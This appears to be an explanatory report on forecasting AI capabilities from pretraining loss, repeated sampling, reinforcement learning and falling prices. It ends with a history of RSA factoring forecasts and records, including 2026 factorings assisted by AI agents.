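
After OpenAI published the losses of its models in November 2026, Eliezer Yudkowsky commented that nobody on Earth had predicted which capabilities would appear at which level of loss (quoted in Mowshowitz 2026, *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*). The comment is fair for skills as a whole, although the GPT-4 predictions succeeded on a few narrow tests.

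### OpenAI's loss record

In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, argues that modern AI methods mostly harness an intelligence that comes from learning to predict a very large body of text. He wants developers to compare their models by loss and to use loss in shared safety standards. As a first step, he published the loss of OpenAI's base models (models before any reinforcement learning) on a fixed sample of the company's own code.

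*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) analyses data on 13 models since GPT-3.5 for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026, and has since fallen by 0.156 a year, about seven times as fast. The usual scaling laws would have suggested a slowdown. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), a Swedish news report, gives METR's range for the multiple as four to ten, depending on how one fits the trend.

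Language models can improve a lot while their loss barely changes. Mowshowitz points out that loss differed little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came out almost three years later. OpenAI's models improved enormously in that time, mainly because the company trained them by reinforcement learning to reason at length before answering. Lorica (2026) reports in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that GPT-4o and the reasoning model o3 had roughly the same loss, but capability scores of 127 and 149. Anyone who forecast skills from loss would have expected almost no progress between 2023 and 2025.

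Loss fell faster in 2026, but according to Techkoll, neither Epoch AI's capability index nor METR's own shows a matching speedup in capabilities. Three METR researchers suggest that models also differ in how well they use a long series of output tokens, and that progress in this skill raises test scores without changing loss much. This hypothesis fits what happened with o3. At OpenAI, loss barely moved while capability rose, and later loss fell quickly while capability rose at about the same rate as before.

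The cause of the break is also in dispute. The LessWrong user gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, thinks the simplest explanation is that OpenAI was catching up. On this account, the company had failed to scale up pretraining for about two years, and when it solved the problem in early 2026, it could apply the research accumulated in that time all at once, using computers it already had. The steep stretch would then come partly from a hardware overhang inside one company, and should level off once OpenAI has used it up. The philosopher Toby Ord worries that the shape may come from the way OpenAI measured loss. Mowshowitz doubts this, but notes that the sample of code was small.

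Raschka would like to see the same graph with training compute on the horizontal axis instead of the date. Without it, the record is not a scaling curve, and outsiders can't tell how much of the recent fall came from OpenAI using more compute and how much from better methods.

### Better methods that need large computers

Kaplan led the 2020 work on scaling laws and is now chief science officer at Anthropic. In response to Pachocki, Kaplan (2026) published Anthropic's own loss curve in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He agrees that loss can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining, but objects that it leaves out reinforcement learning. He also writes that most of the growth in capabilities in recent years has come from algorithmic progress. Anthropic trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026 with fewer than 10^26 operations, less than five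 times what GPT-4 took in 2022. By the 2020 power law, five times the compute would lower loss by only about 7%.

This seems to weaken forecasts based on compute, though Kaplan still calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. Both statements can be true if researchers need a lot of compute to find better methods.

*How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* (Josephson, 2025), a guest article for Epoch AI, divides algorithmic improvements into those that help at any scale and those that help only, or mainly, in large models. In a small model of 165 million parameters, three improvements of the first kind together cut the compute needed by a factor of 3.5. The transformer, which is of the second kind, cuts it by a factor of 10 to 50 at large scale, and Josephson attributes perhaps 99% of the total gain to the second kind. *Multi-query attention*, a way of saving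 memory, also belongs to this group. It looked unimportant when researchers tried it on small models in 2019, but became valuable once models were large enough to run short of memory.

His team ran its experiments at only one small size and took the large-scale gains from other people's work. The evidence for the transformer is more direct, because the experiments comparing it with the LSTM measured the gap between them growing. But the transformer was already well ahead at small scale, so "appears only in large models" is too strong for the most important case. The same experiments found that a better training procedure and later refinements of the transformer each saved about the same factor of compute at every size.

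Tom Davidson, who studies how quickly AI might improve itself, has objected that researchers can extrapolate from small experiments. Josephson replies that a "small" experiment at a leading company may use hundreds of advanced chips.

Patel and Han measured how much better text and better model designs had each reduced the compute needed for training. They combined each year's published model design with each year's best public text, for 2019 to 2025, and trained small models with up to 10^19 operations. Loss isn't a fair way to compare models trained on different text, so they used scores on ten relatively easy tests. Better text had reduced the compute needed by a factor of 12.0, and better model designs by a factor of only 3.7. They don't conclude that model design hardly mattered, because much of that work went into stopping large training runs from failing, which doesn't help in a small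 experiment. GPT-3 used about 30,000 times as much compute as their largest runs, so their factors may not hold at that scale.

The transformer is a mixed precedent for the dispute between Byrnes and Greenblatt. Its advantage grew with scale, as Greenblatt would expect of a new method. But researchers noticed the advantage within months, on modest hardware, whereas Byrnes expects almost everyone to overlook the method he has in mind.

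### If compute grows more slowly

Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, worked out what follows if better methods do depend on compute. They forecast METR's *time horizon*, the length of software task, measured by how long it takes a person, that an AI system completes half the time. From 2019 to 2025 it doubled about every seven months. Their argument has four steps:

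1. The time horizon depends on training compute multiplied by a factor for the quality of the algorithms.
2. Researchers improve algorithms by running experiments, so the growth of that factor settles down to a fixed multiple of the growth in experimental compute.
3. Both the time horizon and the compute spent on research and training grew at steady rates from 2019 to 2025. This is possible only if the time horizon follows a power law.
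4. The growth rate of the time horizon is therefore proportional to the growth rate of compute, and halving one halves the other.

For example, going from tasks that take a working day to tasks that take a working month requires about 4.4 doublings. That takes two and a half years at seven months per doubling, or five years if compute grows at half the rate.

They checked the third step on two families of models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, whose developers trained models of several sizes with nearly the same methods. Time horizon rose roughly as a power of training compute over about four orders of magnitude, levelling off somewhat at the top. For most of these models they estimated the time horizon from other tests instead of measuring it, and they don't consider the result decisive.

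They then used OpenAI's projections of its spending, in which growth slows from about 2028. On the old trend, AI would complete month-long tasks half the time in 2029, but with the slowdown it would do so in 2033. It would reach an 80% success rate seven years later than on the old trend. The delay is longer for the 80% target because more of the progress towards it falls in the slow years. Since the slowdown isn't expected until about 2028, it is too early to test the forecast.

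The second step is the weakest assumption because it leaves out researchers' labour. The three say their model would no longer hold if AI systems did enough research to speed up progress without more compute. Pachocki thinks AI could help produce a burst of breakthroughs in training methods as early as 2027, a year before the projected slowdown begins.

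## Expensive first results in current AI systems and how fast they became cheap

Running early language models for longer did little to improve their results. Since about 2024, developers have been able to get better results from a trained model by letting it reason for longer or try again. Some capabilities have therefore first appeared at a very high cost per task, and we can check how long they stayed expensive.

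### Trying the same problem many times

Suppose a model solves a problem with probability *p* on each attempt, and the attempts are independent. All *k* attempts fail with probability (1 − *p*)^*k*, so the chance of at least one success is

1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*

If *p* is 0.001, a single attempt nearly always fails, but 1,000 attempts succeed at least once 63% of the time, and 3,000 attempts 95% of the time. On average, the first success takes 1/*p* attempts, or 1,000. If users can run only one attempt, the slowdown factor is 1,000.

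This method, called repeated sampling, depends on having a verifier to pick out the correct answer. If a model writes a thousand memos in response to a legal question, for example, there is no easy way to tell which one is right.

Developers can also train the model on its successful attempts. If that raises *p*, the chance that an attempt succeeds, from 0.001 to 0.2, the model needs five attempts on average instead of 1,000, and each solved problem takes 1/200 as much time on the same chips. DeepMind trained AlphaGo Zero's network on the results of slow searches for the same reason.

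In *Large Language Monkeys* (2024), Brown, Juravsky and colleagues tested repeated sampling by giving models up to 10,000 attempts at each maths or programming problem. Gemma-2B, a small Google model, solved 0.02% of a set of competition programming problems on one attempt and 7.1% within 10,000. On SWE-bench Lite, a set of 300 real problems from open-source software projects, DeepSeek-Coder-V2 solved 15.9% on one attempt and 56% within 250. The best single-attempt system at the time solved 43%.

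If every problem had been equally hard, with a 15.9% chance of being solved on each attempt, five attempts would have solved 58% of them and 250 would have solved practically all. Five attempts actually solved 30%, because the model had a good chance on some problems and almost none on others. Its average success rate on one attempt was therefore not enough to predict how many problems 250 attempts would solve.

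Forecasters therefore need the whole curve of problems solved against attempts made. Brown and colleagues found that the share of problems solved in *k* attempts was often close to e^(*ak*^*b*), where *a* and *b* are constants fitted to each model and task, though at least one model did not follow this formula on formal proofs. Within a model family, the curves had similar shapes but were shifted sideways when plotted against the logarithm of *k*. To reach a given score, a stronger model in a family thus needed a roughly constant fraction of the attempts a weaker one needed, and forecasters can measure that fraction in advance.

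Repeated sampling was sometimes cheaper than a single attempt with another model. An attempt with the DeepSeek model cost 0.72 cents, so five attempts at all 300 problems cost $10.80. One GPT-4o attempt at each problem cost $39 in total and solved 24% of them, fewer than the DeepSeek model solved in five attempts. At 0.72 cents per attempt, 250 DeepSeek attempts would cost $1.80 per problem.

Without a verifier, most of the benefit of extra attempts disappeared. Meta's Llama-3-8B produced at least one correct answer to 82.9% of a set of maths word problems within 100 attempts, and to 98.4% within 10,000. But when Brown and colleagues chose one answer per problem, by majority vote or with a second model trained to judge answers, the extra 9,900 attempts raised the share answered correctly from 40.5% to 41.4% at most. A majority vote will not select a correct answer that appears only once in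 a thousand attempts.

Eight models in the Pythia family solved none of the competition programming problems in 10,000 attempts, possibly because their training data contained less code. These results show only that Pythia's slowdown factor on those problems is very large or infinite.

### Success rates too low to notice

A test with one attempt per question gives a score of zero both to a model that succeeds once in 100,000 attempts and to one that never succeeds. Hu, Liu and colleagues (2023) tried to distinguish such models in *Predicting Emergent Abilities with Infinite Resolution Evaluation*. Their method, PassUntil, keeps sampling until the model has succeeded once or twice, then divides the number of successes by the number of attempts. They stopped at about 100,000 attempts if none had succeeded.

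They trained models of 30 million to 2.4 billion parameters and found success rates of around 1 in 100,000 in small models that would ordinarily have scored zero. These rates rose steadily with size. On most tasks they followed the formula

success rate = e^(−*cN*^(−*α*))

where *N* is the number of parameters and *c* and *α* are fitted constants. This is the same kind of power law that the Apple researchers fitted to accuracy, but with model size in place of training compute. Suppose, for example, that the negative logarithm of the success rate halves with each tenfold increase in size.

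| Size of model | Negative log of success rate | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Smallest | 11.5 | 0.001% |
| 10 times larger | 5.8 | 0.3% |
| 100 times larger | 2.9 | 6% |
| 1,000 times larger | 1.4 | 24% |
| 10,000 times larger | 0.7 | 49% |

An ordinary 100-question test would probably not detect the ability in the first two rows, so it would seem to appear suddenly. A forecaster using PassUntil could start measuring it much earlier.

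Hu and colleagues used their smaller models to predict the largest one's score on a set of programming problems and were off by only 0.05%. However, their next largest model had 1.5 billion parameters, so this was a short extrapolation. Scores on some tasks also rose faster than the formula allows, so it would have underestimated them. The method doesn't suit multiple-choice tests, where guessing among four options already gives a score of 25%.

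### New abilities, or old ones made reliable

Most of the progress in reasoning models has come from *reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards* (RLVR). The model attempts each training problem several times, often eight or sixteen, and a verifier grades the attempts. Training then makes the successful attempts more likely and the failures less likely.

Researchers disagree about whether this training gives a model new abilities or makes existing ones reliable. If it only makes them reliable, giving the untrained model enough attempts will show what the trained model will be able to do. If it adds abilities, there may be no slow prototype of them to find beforehand.

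Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, tested open models on maths, programming and questions about images before and after reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). The RLVR-trained models did better with one attempt per problem, but the base models caught up and then overtook them when given tens or hundreds of attempts. On one set of technical problems, a base model with 32 billion parameters solved about 9% more than its RLVR-trained counterpart within 128 attempts.

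An invented example with two problems shows how a model can get better on one attempt and worse on many.

| | Success on problem A | Success on problem B | Average on one attempt | Average within 256 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 20% | 1% | 10.5% | 96% |
| After training | 90% | 0% | 45% | 50% |

The untrained models' successes came mostly from valid reasoning rather than lucky guesses. Yue and colleagues read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest grade-school problems the models could solve. The untrained model had solved 25 of these, and for 24 at least one attempt contained a valid argument. They concluded that RLVR selects among solutions the untrained model can already produce, whereas *distillation*, training a model on a stronger model's answers, can add new ones.

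Two replies in 2025 defended RLVR. Xumeng Wen and colleagues counted an attempt as correct only if its reasoning was also sound, and found that trained models then continued to outperform untrained ones as the number of attempts increased. Mingjie Liu and colleagues at Nvidia trained a model for much longer and on more varied tasks, and it solved some problems that the untrained model had failed to solve no matter how many attempts it was given.

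*Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (Chen, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) explains the decline with the repeated-sampling formula. A model that succeeds once in eight attempts has perhaps a 12.5% chance of success per attempt, so at least one of 256 attempts is virtually certain to succeed. Further training on that problem can't improve the 256-attempt score, but it makes the model's answers less varied, which can lower its scores on other problems. Most of the training in the experiments went to such problems. Between the 5th and 20th pass through the training problems, the average score on two hard tests rose from 37.3% to 37.7% with one attempt but fell from 75.2% to 70.6% with 256. The model learned to solve some problems that it had failed 256 times before training, but it stopped solving a larger number of others.

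A model usually learns nothing from a problem it always fails. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Cai, Fang and colleagues, 2026) shows why for a common version of RLVR, which scores each attempt by how far its reward is above or below the average for a group of attempts at the same problem. If one attempt in eight succeeds, the average is 0.125, so the success gets a positive score and the seven failures get negative ones. If all eight fail, every reward equals the average, so every score is zero and the model doesn't change. If *p*, the chance that an attempt succeeds, is 0.001, a group of eight contains a success less than 1% of the time.

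To fix this, they found problems the model had failed, or almost failed, in 256 attempts and showed it a few worked solutions before continuing with RLVR. This raised the average score within 256 attempts by 9.8 percentage points over the untrained models, while ordinary RLVR lowered it by 0.5 points. The result is less encouraging for a capability that nobody has yet, because someone has to supply the worked solutions.

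Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) argue in *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* that making single steps reliable can create a new ability. If a problem needs five steps and the model gets each right 30% of the time, it solves the whole problem 0.3^5 = 0.24% of the time. At 70% per step, it succeeds 17% of the time. They tested this by training models only on single operations in four artificial systems of algebra, then giving them problems with two to five operations. The success rate on these longer problems closely tracked the product of the success rates on the steps.

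By their definition, the model with a 0.24% success rate lacks the ability, because it has only a 27% chance of succeeding at least once in 128 attempts. In 1,000 attempts, the chance is 91%. On problems this short, the disagreement with Yue's group is largely about how many attempts to allow before calling something impossible. On long tasks, the number of attempts needed can be impractical. If a task has 100 steps and the model gets each right 80% of the time, it would need about 5 billion attempts. No one will ever see the model succeed that way, although training could make the ability practical by raising the success rate on each step to 99%. Many of METR's long software tasks may be examples, since Epoch AI counts them among those that models could do only after more reinforcement learning.

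Later work has not ended the dispute. *When Is Compositional Reasoning Learnable from Verifiable Rewards?* (2026) cites a theoretical result that in many cases reinforcement learning needs a starting model that already produces good answers often enough. *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind* (2026) finds that the training changes a model's answers but not its internal representation of arithmetic errors. A survey, *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), suggests that the outcome depends on the task. On this view, training makes a model more consistent at what it can already do and may add abilities just beyond that.

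A forecaster should be able to predict much of what RLVR will soon make routine by giving the model a few thousand attempts before RLVR and separately testing the steps in longer tasks. If 256 attempts all fail, that is weak evidence that the model lacks the ability, because its success rate could still be as high as about 1%.

### What happened to the price of o3's puzzle score

ARC-AGI is a set of puzzles that the AI researcher François Chollet published in 2019. Each puzzle shows a few grids of coloured squares before and after a change, and the solver has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. Most people find the puzzles manageable. GPT-3 solved none of them, and GPT-4o, four years later, solved about 5%.

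In December 2024, OpenAI's unreleased model o3 scored 75.7% on the ARC Prize Foundation's puzzle test with six samples per puzzle and 87.5% with 1,024. The larger run used 172 times as much compute and made roughly half as many errors. Gundlach and colleagues estimated that it cost about $3,000 per puzzle. The foundation had paid people about $5 per puzzle, so o3's cost would have had to fall by a factor of about 600 to match theirs.

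A year later, the foundation tested GPT-5.2 Pro, which scored 90.5% at $11.64 per puzzle. The foundation announced a 390-fold improvement over o3, based on an estimate that o3 had cost $4,500 per puzzle. The true figure is uncertain because OpenAI never published a price for the o3 run. The lowest estimate is $3,000 per puzzle, and the foundation at one point thought the run might have cost as much as $30,000 per puzzle. Across that range, the cost fell between 260-fold and 2,600-fold.

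Even the lowest of these is far more than better chips could have contributed in a year. If computing power doubled each year, o3's 600-fold cost disadvantage against humans would have taken about nine years to close, but a different model came within a factor of 2.5 of human costs after one year.

The expensive run was a good sign that cheap solutions to these puzzles would follow, but it was a less reliable guide to other tasks. OpenAI had trained the tested version of o3 on many of the public puzzles. The version it released in April 2025 was a different, much cheaper model that scored only 53% on the puzzles. That model scored about 3% on ARC-AGI-2, a harder successor test released that spring.

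### Olympiad problems in three days, then in exam time

In July 2024, DeepMind's AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2 together solved four of the six problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad, scoring 28 points out of 42, one short of a gold medal. One solution took minutes, and others took up to three days. Human contestants have two sessions of four and a half hours, with three problems in each.

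AlphaProof wrote proofs in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. That gave it a perfect verifier, although mathematicians first had to translate the problems by hand. For the hardest problems, it used its inference time for more training:

1. It generated a large number of variations on the problem, some of them easier.
2. It searched for proofs of these variations and checked them in Lean.
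3. It trained itself on the proofs that passed, and became better at problems of that type.
4. It kept going until it could prove the original problem.

In effect, AlphaProof raised its own *p* on a single problem, at great expense.

A year later, experimental models from Google DeepMind and OpenAI each solved five of the six problems in the 2025 olympiad within the time limits and scored 35 points, enough for a gold medal. They read the problems in English and wrote ordinary proofs, which people graded. In July 2026 the Chinese companies Huawei and Xiaohongshu announced perfect scores on that year's paper.

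Three days is 16 times as long as one exam session, so with computing power doubling every year, the waiting-time formula gives a delay of four years. AI systems met the exam time limit after only one year, but as with protein structure, the fast result came from a different method. Systems that wrote formal proofs were still slow in 2025, when ByteDance's Seed-Prover took three days to reach a silver-medal score.

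The olympiad record is much weaker evidence about cost than the ARC record, because the companies reported hours, which can be cut by running more processors at once. Google said that its model explored many lines of reasoning in parallel, but did not say how many chips it used. Two later releases provide better evidence about cost. In August 2025 Google gave subscribers a faster version of its model, which reached only a bronze-medal standard in the company's own tests. That November the Chinese company DeepSeek published a model that matched the gold-medal score using a lot of inference compute, and anyone with enough chips could download and run it.

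### How fast prices fall

Single cases could be unusual, so several groups have measured prices across many models. In *The plunging price of thought*, the full report behind the 13-fold figure, Roodman (2026) tracked five tests of maths, science and games from 2023 onwards. He looked for the cheapest way to reach each score at each date.

Roodman and Bye give the example of GPQA Diamond, a test of difficult science questions. In January 2025, a model from OpenAI's o3 series could score 75% at an average cost of 30 cents a question. Just under 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna could match that score for 0.04 cents a question, about 725 times less. The cost fell about 80-fold a year, much faster than the average.

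How fast the price falls depends on how new the result is. The price of reaching a given score falls 75-fold a year when a model first reaches it, but 4.7-fold a year two years later. Roodman and Bye suggest that companies can charge extra for a new capability until competitors catch up. Prices also fall faster for maths (16- to 19-fold a year) than for games (7- to 10-fold). An earlier Epoch AI analysis found declines of 9- to 900-fold a year, depending on the test and score, but it didn't account for how many tokens each model used.

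*The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026) gets a far lower figure from 21,024 list prices. It estimates how the price per token changed across the whole market for a given level of capability, instead of following only the cheapest option.

| Estimate | What it follows | Yearly fall in price |
|---|---|---|
| Roodman and Bye | Cheapest way to reach a test score | 13-fold |
| Gundlach and colleagues | Cost of a test score among the best-value models | 5- to 10-fold |
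| Zhu | List price per token at a given capability | 1.7-fold |
| Zhu | List price per token of the same model | 1.07-fold |

These estimates differ partly because they measure different things. The first two rows measure the lowest price of a capability, which a forecaster needs to predict when it will be affordable. Zhu wanted an index for the economy, where many customers don't buy the cheapest suitable model.

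The last row is the most relevant to slow prototypes. A customer who stayed with one model saw its list price fall by only about 7% a year. Nearly all the saving came from switching to a new model, and half of the total fall in Zhu's index happened in two months, February and September 2025, when important new models went on sale.

### Chips, methods and smaller models

Roodman and Bye write that the price of AI has fallen six times as fast as the price of compute. If they are comparing rates on a logarithmic scale, the price of compute falls by a factor of about 1.5 each year. Over 18 months, cheaper chips would then explain a factor of about two in the 725-fold price drop on GPQA Diamond, and other causes would have to explain the remaining factor of nearly 400.

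Gundlach and colleagues measured a 5- to 10-fold yearly fall in price. Better methods account for a threefold fall, which leaves a 1.7- to 3.3-fold fall for cheaper chips and thinner profit margins combined. They define methods broadly, to include better training data, distillation, and *mixture-of-experts* models, which use only part of the network for each token. Among downloadable models, those without the mixture-of-experts design stopped improving on GPQA Diamond at about 60% correct, and most of the more accurate models at a given cost used it.

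Much of the saving comes from smaller models. Jean-Stanislas Denain of Epoch AI gives the example of distillation, in which a company pays once for a large model's slow reasoning, then trains a small model on it to do similar work at a lower cost per token.

Models can also learn to reach the answer in fewer tokens. On FrontierMath, a set of very hard maths problems, o4-mini needed about 43 million tokens to score 27% in April 2025. Eight months later, GPT-5.2 reached the same score with about 5 million. Each of its tokens cost nearly three times as much, so the total cost fell about threefold, a rate of roughly fivefold a year.

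Price can be a poor measure of compute. A reader of the article by Roodman and Bye pointed out that investors have been covering large losses at AI companies, so customers may be paying less than the models cost to run. If the subsidies have grown, the compute needed has fallen more slowly than the price.

### Will reasoning stay expensive?

Toby Ord expects the shift towards inference to impose a lasting cost. He argues, in Denain's account, that reinforcement learning helps mainly by teaching models to make good use of longer outputs. In one early comparison, Ord found that a reasoning model used about 30 times as many tokens as the model it came from, and that most of the improvement came from the extra tokens, which someone has to pay for each time the model runs.

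Ord also thinks that reinforcement learning is a poor substitute for inference. On OpenAI's AIME graphs, scaling up reinforcement learning compute raised scores only about half as much as scaling up inference compute by the same factor. By that measure, matching the gain from 100 times as much inference compute would take 10,000 times as much reinforcement learning compute.

Denain agrees that the newest results are expensive but doubts they will stay that way. He estimates, very roughly, that the price of a given capability falls 5- to 10-fold a year. If it costs $50,000 when an AI can first copy the web interface of a complex economic model, the same task would cost $500 two years later at the faster rate and $2,000 at the slower one. He also gives less weight to the 10,000-fold estimate, partly because better training algorithms can raise the returns to added compute. In one study at much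 smaller scale, performance improved more than twice as fast with added compute under a newer algorithm as under the standard one.

The prices support both arguments, which are mostly about different things. Gundlach and colleagues found that the cost of reaching a fixed score fell, while the cost of running the best models rose 3- to 18-fold a year. Suppose the best available result costs $1,000 today. In a year, the same result would cost $100 to $200, but the best result then available would cost $3,000 to $18,000. A company that always wants the best would face the growing bills that Ord expects. A forecaster who asks when a particular capability will become affordable should use Denain's figures.

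About half of the progress on GPQA Diamond over time was associated with higher spending per question. The share was much smaller on AIME and a software-repair benchmark, possibly because reinforcement learning had helped more on those two.

Ryan Greenblatt, whom Denain cites, adds that the cost should be compared with what a person would charge for the same work. A $50,000 result is expensive if a person could produce it in a morning, but cheap if it would take them a year. Longer tasks use more tokens, so higher costs don't necessarily mean that AI is becoming worse value.

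In his report for GovAI, Ord distinguishes the inference compute that companies use to serve customers from the inference compute they use in training. A company that uses slow reasoning to produce training examples can spread the cost over every later use of the trained model, as it does with other training costs. The expense of slow reasoning then lasts only until the next model has learned from those examples.

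### Results that have not become cheap

Some prices have fallen much more slowly than the steep averages. Gundlach and colleagues found that prices fell 1.7-fold a year among models with the lowest scores on GPQA Diamond, compared with 31-fold among those with the highest. Zhu's index did not fall between January and July 2026, though that is a short period and the uncertainty is wide. Denain expects that companies can shrink a model only so far before it loses its general skills. He also notes that small distilled models tend to do better on tests than in other work, so the measured declines may exaggerate how cheap the full ability has become.

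It is unclear whether the price of finished work has fallen nearly as fast as the price of reaching a given test score. Zhu could not establish that the price of a completed task at a given quality had fallen at all. His data can't rule out a decline either, because they cover only 14 of the 87 models on Epoch AI's list of cheapest options, and he had to apply token counts from summer 2026 to earlier months.

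Another reader of the Roodman and Bye article argued that real work also requires retries, checking software and a person to approve the result, and that these costs fall much more slowly than the cost of reasoning. Suppose an AI reviews a contract for $10 and a lawyer charges $100 to check it. If the AI becomes 13 times cheaper, the client's bill falls by only 8%, from $110 to about $101.

This matters most for tasks without a verifier, where RLVR has no reliable scores to train on. A company that pays experts to judge a few excellent but expensive results may have no cheap way to use those results for training. Olympiad maths is a partial exception, since models learned to write good proofs in English without a formal checker. It is only partial because experts largely agree on whether such a proof is correct.

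For some results, a later drop in price hardly matters. A mathematician needs only one proof of a theorem, and an attacker may need to find a serious security flaw only once. If the result is worth $100,000 to somebody, a system that finds it for $50,000 is already practical, even if the price never falls.

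## Forecasting dangerous capabilities from expensive demonstrations

Anyone preparing for a dangerous capability needs to know when somebody will first be able to use it, and how soon afterwards many people will. Cryptographers have published forecasts of the first of these dates since the 1970s, because a code chosen today may have to withstand the computers built twenty years from now. Many of the predicted dates have passed, so we can check the forecasts.

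### Which RSA keys would fall, and when

RSA is an encryption method whose public key contains the product of two large prime numbers. Anyone who finds the two primes can work out the private key and read the messages. A key's size is the number of bits in the product. According to Scientific American's *Was this record-setting encryption crack a fluke—or the new normal?*, the company RSA Security published a list of such products in 1991 as a challenge, and people still try to factor them.

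Modern methods look for two numbers, *x* and *y*, whose squares leave the same remainder when divided by the product *n*. The largest number that divides both *x* − *y* and *n* is then often one of the primes. For example, if *n* is 91, both 10² and 3² leave a remainder of 9, and 10 − 3 gives the factor 7. For a large *n*, a program builds such a pair from millions of partial results. It collects them in a sieving step, which any number of computers can share, and combines them in a matrix step, which is much harder to divide among computers.

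Factoring should be nearly ideal for forecasting. Checking an answer takes one multiplication. A program that factors a small product is only a small-case demonstration for a larger one, but mathematicians have a good estimate of how the work grows. For the *number field sieve*, the best method since the 1990s, the work is roughly proportional to

e^(1.923 × (ln *n*)^(1/3) × (ln ln *n*)^(2/3))

By this formula, a 1024-bit key takes about 1,200 times as much work to factor as a 768-bit key. The team that factored a 768-bit number in December 2009 put the figure at about a thousand, as quoted in Schneier on Security's *768-bit Number Factored* (2010). So before anyone tried to factor a 1024-bit key, forecasters had an estimate of how much more work it would take.

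The earliest forecasts greatly underestimated the code-breakers. In 1977 Ron Rivest, one of RSA's inventors, estimated that factoring a 125-digit number would take 40 quadrillion years. Seventeen years later, a team using about 1,600 computers factored a 129-digit number in eight months. If Rivest meant one computer of his time, and computers had improved only by doubling in speed every 18 months, 1,600 of them could not have finished that fast until about 2045; better methods made up the difference. In RSA Laboratories' *CryptoBytes* (1995), the mathematician Andrew Odlyzko found that past estimates of how large a number people could factor had all been too low, mainly because nobody had foreseen the new algorithms.

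Factoring methods were still improving quickly at the time. Brent (2000), in *Recent Progress and Prospects for Integer Factorisation Algorithms*, reports that factoring the 129-digit number took about 5,000 MIPS-years (a MIPS-year is a year of computing at a million instructions per second). A slightly larger number later took only about 1,000 MIPS-years with the number field sieve.

Forecasters learned from this and began to assume that methods would keep improving. In 1995, Odlyzko's most conservative projection was that someone would factor a 768-bit number by about 2004, five years before it happened. In a 2010 email, *Re: 2048-bit RSA keys*, he wrote that there had been "practically no progress in algorithms" in the preceding 15 years, and that researchers had used less computing power than he had projected.

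In *Selecting Cryptographic Key Sizes*, Lenstra and Verheul assumed that better hardware and better methods would each halve the cost of factoring every 18 months. They used this to recommend key sizes with a safety margin, and warned readers not to treat their table as a list of dates when keys would be broken. But their assumptions imply dates if we start from the first 512-bit factorisation in August 1999 and hold the budget constant. The table compares these dates with Brent's, which come from a straight line through past records.

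| Size of number | Brent's trend | Lenstra and Verheul's assumptions | The same, with faster hardware only | First factored |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 768 bits | 2009 | 2009 | 2018 | December 2009 |
| 829 bits (RSA-250) | 2012 | 2011 | 2022 | 2020 |
| 862 bits (RSA-260) | 2013 | 2012 | 2024 | September 2026 |
| 896 bits (RSA-896) | 2014 | 2013 | 2026 | September 2026 |
| 1024 bits | 2018 | 2016 | 2033 | Not by December 2026 |

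The assumption about methods changes the forecast date for 896 bits by 13 years, and the forecast without it was correct. Brent had made the same comparison in digits. He expected the record to grow by three or four digits a year from faster hardware alone, or by six or seven if the historical trend continued. The record grew from 155 digits in 1999 to 270 in 2026, or 4.2 a year.

The close match for RSA-896 is partly luck, because the machine time used to set records did not stay constant. The 512-bit number took about 20 years of one PC's time. The 768-bit number took about 2,000 years of one processor core's time, and it was factored on schedule largely because of this 100-fold increase. RSA-250 took about 2,700 core-years, according to Schneier on Security's *RSA-250 Factored* (2020). Researchers used little more machine time in 2020 than in 2009, and the records fell behind the forecasts.

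The team that factored a 768-bit number thought an academic group might factor a 1024-bit number well within the next decade. In *On the Security of 1024-bit RSA and 160-bit Elliptic Curve Cryptography*, Bos, Kaihara and colleagues (2009) forecast more modestly that the risk to 1024-bit keys would be small until at least 2014, and that forecast held up.

### Moving the sieve to graphics chips

Nobody broke the 2020 factoring record for more than six years. On 3 September 2026, Eric Lu of the AI company Cognition announced that he had factored RSA-260, an 862-bit number. *New RSA number factored* (Cook, 2026) reported it the same day. Scientific American's early report found no clear sign that Lu had used AI, but *Bolo faktorizované RSA-260, k novému rekordu pomohli GPU a AI agenti*, a Slovak-language news item by kjfriedo, credits graphics chips (GPUs) and AI agents.

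Sixteen days later, Stephen Weis, a researcher at Anthropic, factored RSA-896 with the company's model Claude and announced the result in *RSA-896* (2026). *Can AI Crack RSA Encryption?* (Eisele, 2026) reports that Claude adapted existing factoring software to run on GPUs. The job used about 30 GPU-years over ten days, equivalent to around 1,100 GPUs running at once.

By the formula, RSA-896 needs 6.7 times as much work as RSA-250, or about 18,000 core-years on the processors of the 2020 record. Each GPU therefore did the work of about 600 cores. The monitoring site *Is RSA broken?* (2026) calls the year's records "faster engineering, not a math break", because they still used the number field sieve. Buying GPUs would not have been enough, because the existing software could not use them without changes. This was a hardware overhang, and it ended when AI greatly reduced the labor of programming.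 A forecaster has to count the compute that a program can use, as Moravec found with the Connection Machine, and a rewrite can raise that amount several hundredfold in a few weeks.

The same formula predicts that factoring a 1024-bit key takes about 30 times as much work as factoring RSA-896, or 900 GPU-years, which is ten months on 1,100 GPUs. A large company or a government could already afford the sieving, though the matrix step may be a problem. Methods are also improving again. Kovacs (2026), in *Google DeepMind's AI Agents Make 1024-Bit RSA Keys Cheaper to Attack*, reports that the agents, working with cryptographers, found a way to factor such keys with less computation and also reduced the computation needed to forge signatures. Ferreira (2026), in *Novel attack slashes computing power needed to crack textbook RSA cryptography*, describes another attack, on RSA without the padding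 that most systems add. A state could perhaps afford this attack, but it is not yet very practical.

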